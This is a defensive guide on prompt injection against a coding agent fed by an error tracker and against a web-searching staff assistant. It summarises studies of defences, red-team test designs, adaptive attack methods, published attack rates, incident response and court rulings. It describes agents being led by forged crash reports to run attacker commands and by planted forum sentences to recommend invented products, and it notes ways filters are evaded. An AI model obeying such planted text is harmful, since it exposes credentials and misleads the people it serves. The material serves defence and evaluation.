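Defences that look only for commands do badly here. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 forged records. Another filter checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It flagged 14 of the 108, and only one for the right reason, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, using false data. Choi and colleagues also measured how some defences affected ordinary work, using an agent that ran GPT-5.2:

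| Defence | Forged data succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts actions by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

One defence adds six random characters, which the attacker can't predict, to field names such as "author" and tells the model to trust only names that contain them. ChatGPT Atlas resisted a related attack because it gives the buttons on a page random identifiers. The random characters don't help when the attacker only needs to add an item to a list, such as a fake payment in a history that the agent totals, because the agent counts the item despite its wrong field names.

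Choi and colleagues also tried deleting punctuation from the fields outsiders write. This cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but it broke web addresses and file paths and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 to 17 percentage points. A company that runs its own MCP server could easily add random field names. Replacing the outsider's value with a label, as AIOpsShield does, is safer wherever the agent doesn't need the value itself.

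### Filters on the open web

A web page has no template that separates trustworthy parts from the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested several cruder defences against WARP, their attack, which adds a sentence to an established page.

The simplest approach was to block eight large sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Across the 176 questions, Co-STORM's reports then cited 12.9 sources on average instead of 14.9, because the agent didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages. Another model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

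The 0.04-point drop may understate how much blocking harms reports. Zhang and colleagues call the grades insensitive because they mostly reflect how well the model writes, and a polished report can lack the complaints that only owners of a product post. Their conclusion that blocking harms reports therefore rests more on this argument than on the measurement. Blocking also does nothing about smaller forums or an attacker's own site, such as the page Germain used for his hot-dog ranking.

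Fluency detection flags text that a language model rates as improbable, such as the strings of gibberish used in some older attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 that had planted text at the end. Their three measures of fluency had AUROC scores between 0.615 and 0.675, with the planted snippets rated more fluent. A filter that removed odd-looking text would therefore have tended to remove real people's comments and keep the advertisements. Removing the most fluent text instead wouldn't help much, because scores this low mean the filter would also discard many well-written genuine comments, and an attacker could evade it by adding a few typing errors.

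A language model could judge each snippet instead. Checking only the user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but didn't measure how many planted sentences the model would catch.

False alarms would be a problem even for a good filter. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight hostile pages per million. At that rate, a filter that caught 90% of planted text and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would catch about seven hostile pages in every million and discard about 10,000 harmless ones. Planted recommendations are probably more common in discussions of products, so a smaller share of the pages flagged there would be harmless.

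The last defence compared finished reports to look for distortion caused by planted text. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the comparison can't detect the attack. They are probably right, because the attack changes only a sentence or two, but their baseline exaggerates the effect because its clean reports answer different questions. An operator also wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

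### Weigh the sources

An operator can also rank sources by how far it trusts them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple formula for this:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

Reliability is set to 0.90 for government pages and 0.40 for user-generated ones, and a page's score is its similarity multiplied by its reliability. A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.36 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.45.

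On 120 health documents, the weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. They did much less against planted documents, which took 14 of the 50 top-five places across ten questions, compared with 16 without the weights. The weights helped on four questions, made no difference on four and made results worse on two. These planted documents had accurate labels, and documents with false labels were harder to suppress.

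*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) offers a more elaborate version for web search. When sampling documents, it favours those with better search rankings or reliability scores, and it provides a mathematical guarantee of robustness that holds with high probability. WARP is hard for such methods to handle because the planted sentence sits on a page that already ranks well. Weighting also can't help in a data void.

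The operator has to base each source's weight on something an attacker can't write, such as the site's address. Research agents already respond to signs of authority in the text itself, which an attacker can invent. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, agents adopted a false conclusion 61% of the time when it was presented as a research paper and 37.5% of the time when it was presented as a social media post. Gemini Deep Research adopted 54% of false conclusions attributed to prestigious institutions and 8% of those attributed to obscure ones.

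The strictest form of weighting is a list of approved sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a service can trust the sources on its list, but the list can't cover every question. The example company could use a list for medicines and investments, where a false answer would do the most harm, and have the assistant decline questions the list doesn't cover.

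### Look for a second source

A research agent could also check a claim against other sources before repeating it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested two ways to do this on DeerFlow, an open-source agent, with three models. One was a prompt instructing the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. The other was a second agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim.

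| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The ranges cover the three models. Using both defences worked best for two of them but worse than either defence alone for the third. One likely reason is that the second agent searched the same sources, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them.

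Five models checked every document beforehand, and the researchers kept only those that all five recognised as misleading. Agents built on some of the same models still adopted the documents' conclusions during a long research task. They did so 85.5% of the time when the document arrived just before they wrote the report, and 40.5% when it was there from the start. The best time to check is therefore probably between the last search and the writing. Asking in a fresh request only whether one claim is true may work better than a general reminder to be careful.

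Agents may also neglect better evidence they could easily have found. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer to collections that still contained the correct records. Four strong models lost 66 to 88 percentage points of accuracy because they didn't reliably check the records when a ready-made answer was available.

Even a diligent agent has to count authors instead of pages, because several pages can repeat one person's claim. One attacker wrote all the FORGE documents, and several blogs copied Germain's ranking. An operator could use ordinary software to ensure that the assistant recommends a product only if sites with different owners mention it. This rule would have stopped the single-page version of WARP whenever the fictitious name appeared nowhere else. It would also exclude some genuine new products, and an attacker could get around it by posting on several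 sites. None of these studies tested such a rule.

### Show where a claim came from

Citations are meant to help readers judge an answer for themselves, but they also make it more persuasive. In an experiment with paid participants, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that five citations did not raise trust more than one. Random citations reduced trust, so readers notice some bad ones. According to *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), Li and Aral found in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) that citations can raise trust even when they are incorrect.

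The best evidence that citations help comes from a study of a data-analysis chatbot, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). Each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. People who had these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who had no explanation did.

This probably doesn't carry over to planted web pages, because a planted page supports the false claim, whereas the steps behind a false claim about data conflict with it.

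A label would tell readers more if it said who could have written the source, for example "one comment on a public forum, posted three days ago". The coding agent's approval prompts need the same kind of label, such as "this command comes from a crash report that anyone can submit". Ordinary software should write these labels from the company's inventory of inputs, because a model that has mistaken a stranger for a maintainer will put the maintainer's name on the label.

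## Measure how often the system is fooled

The most important rates in the example company's loss estimates come from tests of other people's systems. The company can stage attacks on its own systems to measure two of these rates itself, the chance of exposure and the chance that the system acts on what it reads. The coding agent does harm through the commands it runs and the staff assistant through the answers it gives, so each needs its own test.

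### Test the coding agent on a copy of the feed

1. Create a second project in the error tracker and fill it with recent genuine reports, minus customers' details. Connect the agent to this copy, and keep the model, instructions and permissions the same as in daily use.
2. Write planted reports, each with a false diagnosis and a command. Use only package names and web addresses that the company controls or that nobody can register. Shah's commands in *LogJack* all pointed to example.com, a domain set aside for examples.
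3. Mark each planted report by its ID in a list outside the feed. A visible label such as "test" could tip off the agent.
4. Add harmless reports that resemble attacks, such as a closed incident that mentions the command an engineer used to fix it.
5. Replace the command-line tool with one that records each command and returns a reply without running it. Use an isolated machine in case the agent finds another way to run commands.
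6. Ask for an ordinary repair in the words developers use, start a new session each time, and run every planted report several times.

Shah's software ended each session at the first dangerous command, because anything the agent did afterwards would partly be a reaction to the fake reply. A company that does the same will undercount the dangerous commands per session.

The instructions used in the test need to closely match those in real use. On the six of Shah's records whose commands would have started an attacker's program, GPT-4o issued such a command in 22 of 30 trials under ordinary instructions, and in 28 of 30 when the instructions told it to carry out fixes directly. If some of the company's developers have told their agents to fix things without asking, the company should test those instructions too.

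### Replay searches for the staff assistant

The company can copy the simulator from the WARP experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues altered search results on their way to the agent and left the live web alone:

1. Collect questions that employees have asked and reword each one several ways. Zhang and colleagues had a model write ten versions of each starting question, with different grammar, formality, urgency and location.
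2. Run the questions with nothing altered and save every search result. Note which publicly editable pages come up most often.
3. Invent a product whose name appears nowhere else, so that ordinary software can search the answers for it, and write one sentence recommending it. Zhang and colleagues showed the model that wrote their planted text only 80% of the questions, so the rest tested whether the text worked on wording its writer hadn't seen.
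4. Run the questions again. Whenever the search returns one of the chosen pages, the simulator adds the sentence to the end of its snippet. Otherwise it adds nothing.
5. Repeat with three pages altered, and then with every page from one forum.

The last step shows what an attacker could achieve with more effort. When Zhang and colleagues altered every page from one forum instead of a single page, STORM's exposure rose from 76.2% to 90.3%, and its chance of naming the product after exposure rose from 48.6% to 56.9%.

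This test requires access to the search step, but many commercial assistants search on the vendor's servers. A company that uses such a product can instead send saved search results that it has altered to the same vendor's model through its API. The company would learn whether the model repeats the planted sentence but still have to guess how often the real search finds the page.

### Record five things in every run

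| Measure | Coding agent | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The error tracker returned the planted report | The search returned an altered page |
| Detection | The agent warned the developer about the report | The answer warned about the source or the claim |
| Action | The agent issued the planted command or another dangerous one | The answer named the invented product or cited the altered page |
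| Task completion | The agent fixed the real crash | The assistant answered the question |
| Behaviour on clean inputs | Dangerous commands and false warnings when nothing is planted | Errors and false warnings when nothing is planted |

A run is evidence of resistance only if the altered page reaches the assistant. If that happens in 34 of 160 runs, the other 126 don't show whether the assistant would have repeated the page's claim.

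Product mentions and page citations need to be counted separately. After exposure to the altered page, Co-STORM cited it in every report but named the product in only about half.

Detection and action also need separate scores, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In *LogJack*, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 128 of 160 trials and Kimi K2.5 in only 34, yet they ran the planted command at similar rates (8.8% and 11.9%). An agent can flag the text and still run the command unless the operator's software blocks commands after a warning.

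An agent that resists a false report without noticing that it is false keeps its own session safe, but the report stays in the feed for the next developer's agent. If the agent notices and warns the developer, the company can delete the report.

Task completion is a poor sign of safety, because an agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training agents to resist prompt injection, tested a defence called SecOPD against a strong attack. The agent finished 92.5% of the users' tasks but also carried out the attacker's task 30% of the time.

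A low attack success rate can be equally misleading. The PromptGuard filter discards any tool result it flags. Against one set of attacks on a small model, it cut the attack success rate to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16% of users' tasks, compared with 32% without any defence. The filtered agent finished 64% when nobody attacked. With such a filter, an attacker could stop the company's agent from working just by planting text that the filter recognises.

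### What a zero proves

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the planted command in none of its 160 trials. That doesn't make its true rate zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which (1−p)^n, the chance of no successes in n independent trials, falls to 2.5%:

upper limit after zero successes = 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7 ÷ n

When n is 160, the limit is 2.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful attack over the five sessions in the company's estimate is about 11%, if the sessions are independent. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of getting past the company's controls and the $200,000 loss gives an expected loss of about $11,000, even though the agent never failed the test.

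| Trials without a success | Upper limit for one session | Upper limit over five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.8% | 37% |
| 160 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The trials weren't independent, because Shah ran 32 records five times each and some texts work far more reliably than others. The company can avoid this problem by running each text in five sessions and counting it as one success for the attacker if it works in any of them. Sonnet's result then becomes 0 of 32, and the formula gives an upper limit of 10.9% for the chance that a similar text works at least once in five sessions. That is almost the same as the earlier 11%, but it no longer depends on how the sessions are related.

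A company with a fixed budget should therefore write more texts instead of repeating the same ones. The limit still applies only to texts like those in the test, and an attacker has no reason to stick to those.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker writes a text in advance and sends it once, while an adaptive attacker tries a text, sees how the agent responds, and rewrites it. Real attackers can usually adapt by practising in private on the model the company uses.

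He and colleagues used two automated adaptive attacks, in which one language model rewrites the planted text and another scores how close the agent came to obeying it. The first, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), develops several rewrites at a time and drops the ones that score badly. The second, a genetic search, keeps a varied population of texts and evolves it over many generations. Each attack makes about 250 attempts per task.

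The genetic search hijacked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of 40 tasks, although OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source. The models that wrote and scored the attacks had four billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, so a serious attacker could probably do better. Earlier studies had reported that fixed attacks succeeded against SecOPD at rates near zero, but the genetic search succeeded 30% of the time. *LogJack* also cites work by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

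The company can run an adaptive test with the equipment it already has. After each failed attempt, it gives the session record to an attacking model and asks for a better text. It should limit the number of attempts and report the success rate alongside that limit. It should also rerun the best texts in new sessions, because a text that worked once in 250 attempts may have worked by chance.

### More training attacks, weaker defence

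Developers use automated attackers for training as well as testing. They keep the texts that fool the model and train it to resist them. He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that finds more of these texts produces a better-defended model.

The study used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. The tools attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 test cases that each paired a user's task with an attacker's task. The study then trained each small model on each tool's successful attacks in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to copy correct actions recorded in advance. Reinforcement learning lets the model act and rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

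Finally, the team tested every trained model on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, a different benchmark. It tried a fixed attack, TAP and the genetic search, none of which had supplied training texts, and reported the most successful. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks that attack hijacked. The last column is for He and colleagues' own attacking tool.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's texts | Trained on PISmith's texts | Trained on PIPETTE's texts |
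|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith found more working texts than RL-Hammer against both models, but its texts gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. PISmith's collection for Llama was also barely larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 texts compared with 1,671), so only the Qwen comparison, with 7,132 texts against 4,282, really tests the effect of size.

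The rates are also higher than an operator should expect in ordinary use. The team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

According to He et al., this happens because once an attacking tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it reuses that trick everywhere. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer satisfied its variety check by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

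PIPETTE measures variety by technique. A language model describes how each successful text works, and the software groups the descriptions into a dictionary of techniques. The attacking model then earns an extra reward:

extra reward = success (0 or 1) × (1 − how fully the known techniques explain the text, from 0 to 1)

A reworded copy of an old trick earns almost nothing. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 texts for Qwen, so a large collection does no harm in itself. It had only 16% more texts than PISmith's, but the number of hijacked tasks under reinforcement learning fell from 19 to 8, which suggests that variety accounted for most of the drop.

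The complete system also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. Adaptive attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on the three models tested. The training did little harm to ordinary work. Qwen3-4B finished 65% of clean tasks after training, up from 62%, though a larger Qwen model finished fewer of its tasks while under attack.

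The 10% rate comes from four tasks out of 40, so the true rate could be as high as 24%. The second check would also do little against Tenet's false error report, because running a recommended fix is consistent with a request to fix the error.

The example company should therefore plant reports that use a range of techniques. Ten reworded copies of one false "Resolution" section count as one technique, so the set also needs invented procedure numbers, forged records and false claims that an engineer has approved the fix. When a vendor advertises thousands of test attacks, the company should ask how many techniques they cover.

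### Rates that developers publish

Developers test their models against prompt injection before release, and many publish the results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. The figures below come from 2025 and 2026 and differ greatly in what they measure.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |
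| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's coding test with an adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same coding test | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with text hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results | 3.77% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and its figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The reported rate for ten attempts is close to 38%, but the rate for 100 is far below 99%, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly.

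The coding results, which Digital Applied (2026) took from Anthropic's system card, are harder to interpret. A rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario could mean that the attacker succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios or that 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded. In the second case, 200 independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success. An operator needs to know which rate it is before using it in a damage estimate.

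OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average across its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI also reported a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text. That rate is 75 times lower, but it doesn't apply to open inputs, where the hostile text comes from a third party.

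Results are comparable when the same attacker made the same number of attempts in the same environment. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were tested this way, so it is meaningful that Fable 5's rate is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, which scored between 2.94% and 3.77%, can also be compared with one another. But Fable 5's 0.41% and Sol's 3.77% come from different tests, so they aren't evidence that Fable 5 is nine times safer.

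Outside benchmarks are the best basis for comparing companies. Opus 4.5 did better on Gray Swan's benchmark than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, whose attack success rates reached 92%. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the lowest rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Developers' own disclosures are less consistent. When VentureBeat compared three developers around the time of GPT-5.2, only one had published rates by number of attempts and with safeguards on and off.

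Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but that comparison doesn't measure how well Astra resists planted text. Anthropic announced the successors to its models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company choosing between current models should use the prompt injection section of each system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to decide which models to test. It needs to run its own tests because no developer has tested the models with the company's error feed, instructions and permissions.

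### A pass rule based on the damage

The pass mark should depend on what a failure costs. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $5,000 from one planted item, calculated from the upper limit of the measured rate instead of the rate itself.

A successful attack on the coding agent has a 50% chance of getting past the other controls and costing $200,000, so the expected loss per success is $100,000. The chance of at least one success in five sessions must therefore stay at or below 5%. To show this, the company must run 72 different attack texts in five sessions each and see no successes. If one text works, the company needs 110 texts in total. It should count any dangerous command that the agent wouldn't have issued on clean inputs as a success for the attacker, even if the command isn't the planted one.

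An answer from the staff assistant that names the invented product costs about $300 on average, including wasted purchases and the rare purchase that brings in malware. Over 100 relevant questions, the expected loss reaches $5,000 if the assistant names the product in 16.7% of its answers. If it names the product in 20 of 200 answers to replayed questions on varied topics, the upper limit on its true rate is 15%, so it passes.

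An assistant that is fooled one time in ten can therefore pass, while a coding agent that is fooled 0 times in 160, as Sonnet was, fails. The company should repeat both tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, and whenever a vendor updates a model without changing its name.

The number of texts doesn't matter if the attacking model in an adaptive test finds one that works nearly every time, because the company has to assume that a real attacker could find it too. The coding agent then passes only if a successful attack would cost the company $10,000 or less, and the company has to meet that limit by narrowing the agent's credentials and isolating its machine.

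## Respond to an incident and settle who fixes the cause

Tests cover only the kinds of text the company thought to try, so it also needs a way to detect a successful attack, a plan for the hours after it, and some idea of whom to press for a lasting fix.

### Why no alarm goes off

Endpoint security tools watch each computer for known malware and suspicious behaviour, and firewalls block connections that break a rule. Both can easily miss Tenet's attack, because the agent runs a common command under the developer's own account.

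The absence of an alert doesn't mean the absence of a trace. Many endpoint tools also record which program started which, so the company may already hold the whole sequence: the agent started npx, npx downloaded a package, and the package contacted an outside server. The company can write its own alert for this, based on three signs:

- A program that the agent started downloads a package that is neither in the project's list of dependencies nor on an approved list.
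- Such a program contacts an address that no company machine has contacted before.
- The agent's own settings change, or someone uses its credentials from an unfamiliar place.

Any one of these alone will produce false alarms, because developers often try new packages. A new package followed within a minute by a new address is much rarer. The company can also leave a fake access key among the developer's environment variables. No genuine program has a reason to use it, so any attempt to log in with it means somebody has copied the variables.

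Ghostjacking, Tenet's later attack, would leave none of this evidence on the laptop, because the agent changed Cloudflare's settings through a legitimate connection. Someone has to read Cloudflare's record of changes to find the evidence.

### Link each action to the text behind it

Security logs record what ran but not why. To tell whether the agent was fooled or a developer wanted a new tool, the company has to save the developer's request, every tool result with its source and item number, every command, and who or what approved it. It should save the raw text, since the jqwik library hid its message from anyone looking at the terminal, and keep the records where the agent can't edit them. Planted memories can take months to show their effects, so a week of records isn't enough.

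Tracing an action is then mostly a text search. If the agent ran an unfamiliar package, for example, the investigator looks for the first place its name appears in the session. If that is a crash report, every other session that received the report is suspect too. If the name doesn't appear before the agent's command, the model may have recalled or invented it.

The search fails when the agent writes its own dangerous command instead of copying the planted one, as some models in *LogJack* did. The investigator can then replay the session on an isolated machine, several times with the suspect item and several times without it. If the dangerous command appears only with the item, the item is probably the cause. One replay of each kind is weak evidence because the model's output varies between runs.

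### Look for one source behind many answers

The staff assistant runs no programs, so signs of a planted web page appear in its answers. An operator can count how often each page or product name appears in answers on a topic. A high count is weak evidence of planting, because research agents also return repeatedly to legitimate pages. A better sign is a name that appeared in no answers last month and now appears in several, all of which rely on one page or on pages a few days old.

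The example company would probably miss even this. It estimated ten bad answers in six months, fewer than two a month among roughly 4,000. The vendor sees the assistant's answers for all its customers and could notice the same pattern far sooner.

### After a false error report

If the agent refused the command, as Nutrient's did, the company only has to do the third step below. If the command ran, the order of the steps matters, because stolen keys work until somebody cancels them.

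1. Stop the agent and disconnect the computer from the network. Closing the agent's window may leave the attacker's package running. Tell the other developers to keep their agents away from the error feed.
2. Revoke every credential that the computer could read, working from another machine. Tenet Security lists cloud keys, GitHub and Sentry tokens, and Git credentials among the things within an attacker's reach. Creating a new key isn't enough if the old one still works. Then check what each credential did after the false report arrived.
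3. Save a copy of the planted report and delete the original. Search the feed for others that share its package name, address or wording. Replacing the public DSN achieves little, since the new one will also be in the website's code. Look for copies as well, such as a ticket or a summary by another agent.
4. Check what later sessions will load: the agent's saved notes, its settings, its list of MCP servers and any AGENTS.md file. Restore them from a version older than the report.
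5. Review all code that the agent or the developer's account has committed since the report arrived, starting with new dependencies and changes to the build pipeline. If the company has released any of that code, its customers are now part of the incident.
6. Rebuild the computer. Add the report to the company's test set, with its command pointing somewhere harmless, before anyone reconnects an agent to the feed.

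The company should study the attacker's package only after the second step. A package can send everything out in seconds, so there is no time to first find out what it took and then respond selectively.

If the stolen credentials opened customer data, the company may also have a legal duty to notify regulators or the customers themselves.

### After a false answer

1. Save the answer in full, with the question, the time, the links and a copy of each linked page. Google generates its AI summaries anew for every query, so nobody can rely on seeing the same one twice, as a Berlin court noted in LG Berlin II (2026).
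2. Find out who relied on it, since some of them may not have acted yet. Search the saved answers for the false claim as well as the page's address, because an assistant can repeat a claim without linking to its source. For a product, ask whoever pays the invoices.
3. Compare the answer with its sources. If a page contains the claim, the page is the problem. If no page does, the model made it up, and removing a page won't help.
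4. Block the page in the company's own assistant, and delete the claim from its memory if it has one.
5. Report the page to the site's moderators or host and to the search engine, and report the answer to the company that runs the answer engine.
6. Correct the record. Tell the employees who saw the answer what was wrong with it. A public correction should state the truth prominently and repeat the false wording as little as possible, because Germain suspects that his own article exposing the hot-dog hoax helped to keep it alive.

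In 2026, Google's AI Overviews wrongly connected two Munich publishers with fraud. According to the judgment in their case, LG München I (2026), the publishers saw the false summaries on 20 and 26 January. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form. They filled in the form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

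Google later changed the summary to warn readers against confusing the publisher with a dubious firm. In court, Google disputed that the original texts had appeared as the publishers described, but the judges accepted copies attached to emails and a printout of the whole results page. The publishers would have had a much weaker case if they had kept only a note of what they read.

### Who should fix the coding agent?

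Tenet reported its attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", according to The Hacker News. It also switched on a filter for one specific string, which Hackread describes as the text in Tenet's own demonstration, so an attacker can get past the filter by using a different string.

Daniel Vaughan's guide to defending Codex adds that Sentry was referring to the point where reports arrive and left the underlying fix to the companies that make models and agents. Sentry has a good argument about filtering reports on arrival, because genuine error messages are full of code, file paths and commands. A filter strict enough to stop a persuasive false report would also discard many real ones.

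Tenet agrees with much of this. It calls the flaw "a limitation of the models themselves" and says the last chance to catch the attack is when the agent acts. Tenet sells protection at that point and has released a free tool, Agent-JackStop, to harden Cursor and Claude Code. But its reasoning doesn't depend on its commercial interest, because the same text could arrive through a support ticket or a GitHub issue, as The Next Web points out.

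But Tenet's post describes a flaw between Sentry's intake and its MCP server, which passes strangers' text to agents as if it were trusted output. Sentry's argument about intake doesn't apply to the server. Sentry could stop a message from displaying as a "Resolution" section, or let customers withhold the free-text fields from agents. Neither change would stop plausible advice written in plain sentences, but the first would remove the formatting that made Tenet's report look like Sentry's own guidance.

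Google's position on filters is similar to Sentry's on intake. Its reward programme excludes the guardrail bypasses that Harsh Shah reported, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". The exclusion is understandable, because reward programmes pay for faults that engineers can repair, and anyone can find a new wording that a filter misses. It also gives researchers less reason to look for bypasses, while customers may take the filter for a security boundary. Shah also reported the weakness in Microsoft's filter to Microsoft.

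Tenet says it hijacked agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, but the accounts of agentjacking in The Next Web, The Hacker News and Hackread quote no response from the three companies. In other cases, all three have closed specific attack routes that researchers found, such as the hidden button in Cursor. However, Anthropic rejected the TrustFall report, and OpenAI doubts that a complete solution is possible.

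The makers of agents are best placed to fix the cause because they decide whether an agent runs a command from a crash report without asking first. Sentry can make the attack harder, but operators shouldn't wait for either to act.

### Google's rule and the forums' rules

On 15 May 2026 Google stated that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) reports that the change added no new rules, and Google said it wanted to clarify that the policies cover all of its search. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Anyone can report a page, but Google says it will use the reports to improve its automatic detection and doesn't promise to act on any particular report.

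The policy is well suited to a page like Germain's, which exists only to carry the false claim. It is much less suited to a planted comment, because the comment sits on a legitimate site that Google doesn't want to remove. Google's examples of link spam include forum comments with promotional links, but the sentences in the WARP experiments didn't need a link. The policy also covers only Google's search, so other answer engines can still repeat a page that Google has demoted.

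That leaves much of the work to forum moderators, most of them volunteers. Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community, banned all discussion of peptides because covert advertising had overwhelmed them, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. One moderator described a post that seemed to come from someone worried about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. Once the post had attracted comments, its author added a link to the app. A moderator who checked the post when it first appeared would have seen only a request for advice.

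The ban also silences people with honest questions about peptides. Tingwei Zhang, one of the WARP researchers, told 404 Media that a moderator can't forbid a restaurant recommendation just because it might mislead a language model, and he thinks the problem is more the AI companies' responsibility. His colleague Hal Triedman said that these systems depend on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia for their credibility while promoters put those same sites under strain. Reddit replied that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. That may stop some bots, but not people who are paid to post.

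Zhang has the better argument, because the answer engine's developers decide how much weight to give one comment, and the people who run a forum can't know which of its comments an engine will pick up.

### Two German courts on who speaks

The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26) addresses the question from the side of the people an answer harms. German law treats a search engine that only lists links as an indirect contributor, which has to act only once somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable for the AI Overviews, for these reasons:

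- The summaries answered the query in their own words and under their own headings. They began by confirming the suspicion and ended with advice on what to do.
- Some statements appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source listed didn't mention the publishers at all.
- Google introduced the system, and only Google can influence its algorithms.
- Earlier judgments had protected search engines because nobody could use the web without them. People can manage without AI Overviews, since the links are still there.
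- Readers could have checked the links, but the summary made sense on its own and gave them no reason to. German courts treat newspaper headlines in the same way.

Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information, and it submitted critical customer reviews of the publishers. The court replied that Google could at least have compared its summary with the pages behind it, and hadn't done so even after the complaints. The court also found that the law would have a gap if Google were not responsible, because the publishers couldn't sue the people who wrote those pages, which never made the claim.

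The order forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Connor (2026) reported in June, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that the order is a preliminary injunction and that Google said it would appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin court rejected a perfume company's complaint that Google's AI answers used its trademarks to recommend imitations. It found that Google doesn't steer the content of the answers and only provides the technical means of presenting other sites' content. The two cases involve different laws, since a trademark claim requires that Google use the name in its own commercial communication. Still, the courts disagree about how far Google controls what its system writes.

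German courts have not settled whether companies are liable for what their generative AI systems say. Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as evidence that the courts are converging on liability, and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is too strong, because he leaves out the Berlin ruling and the Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

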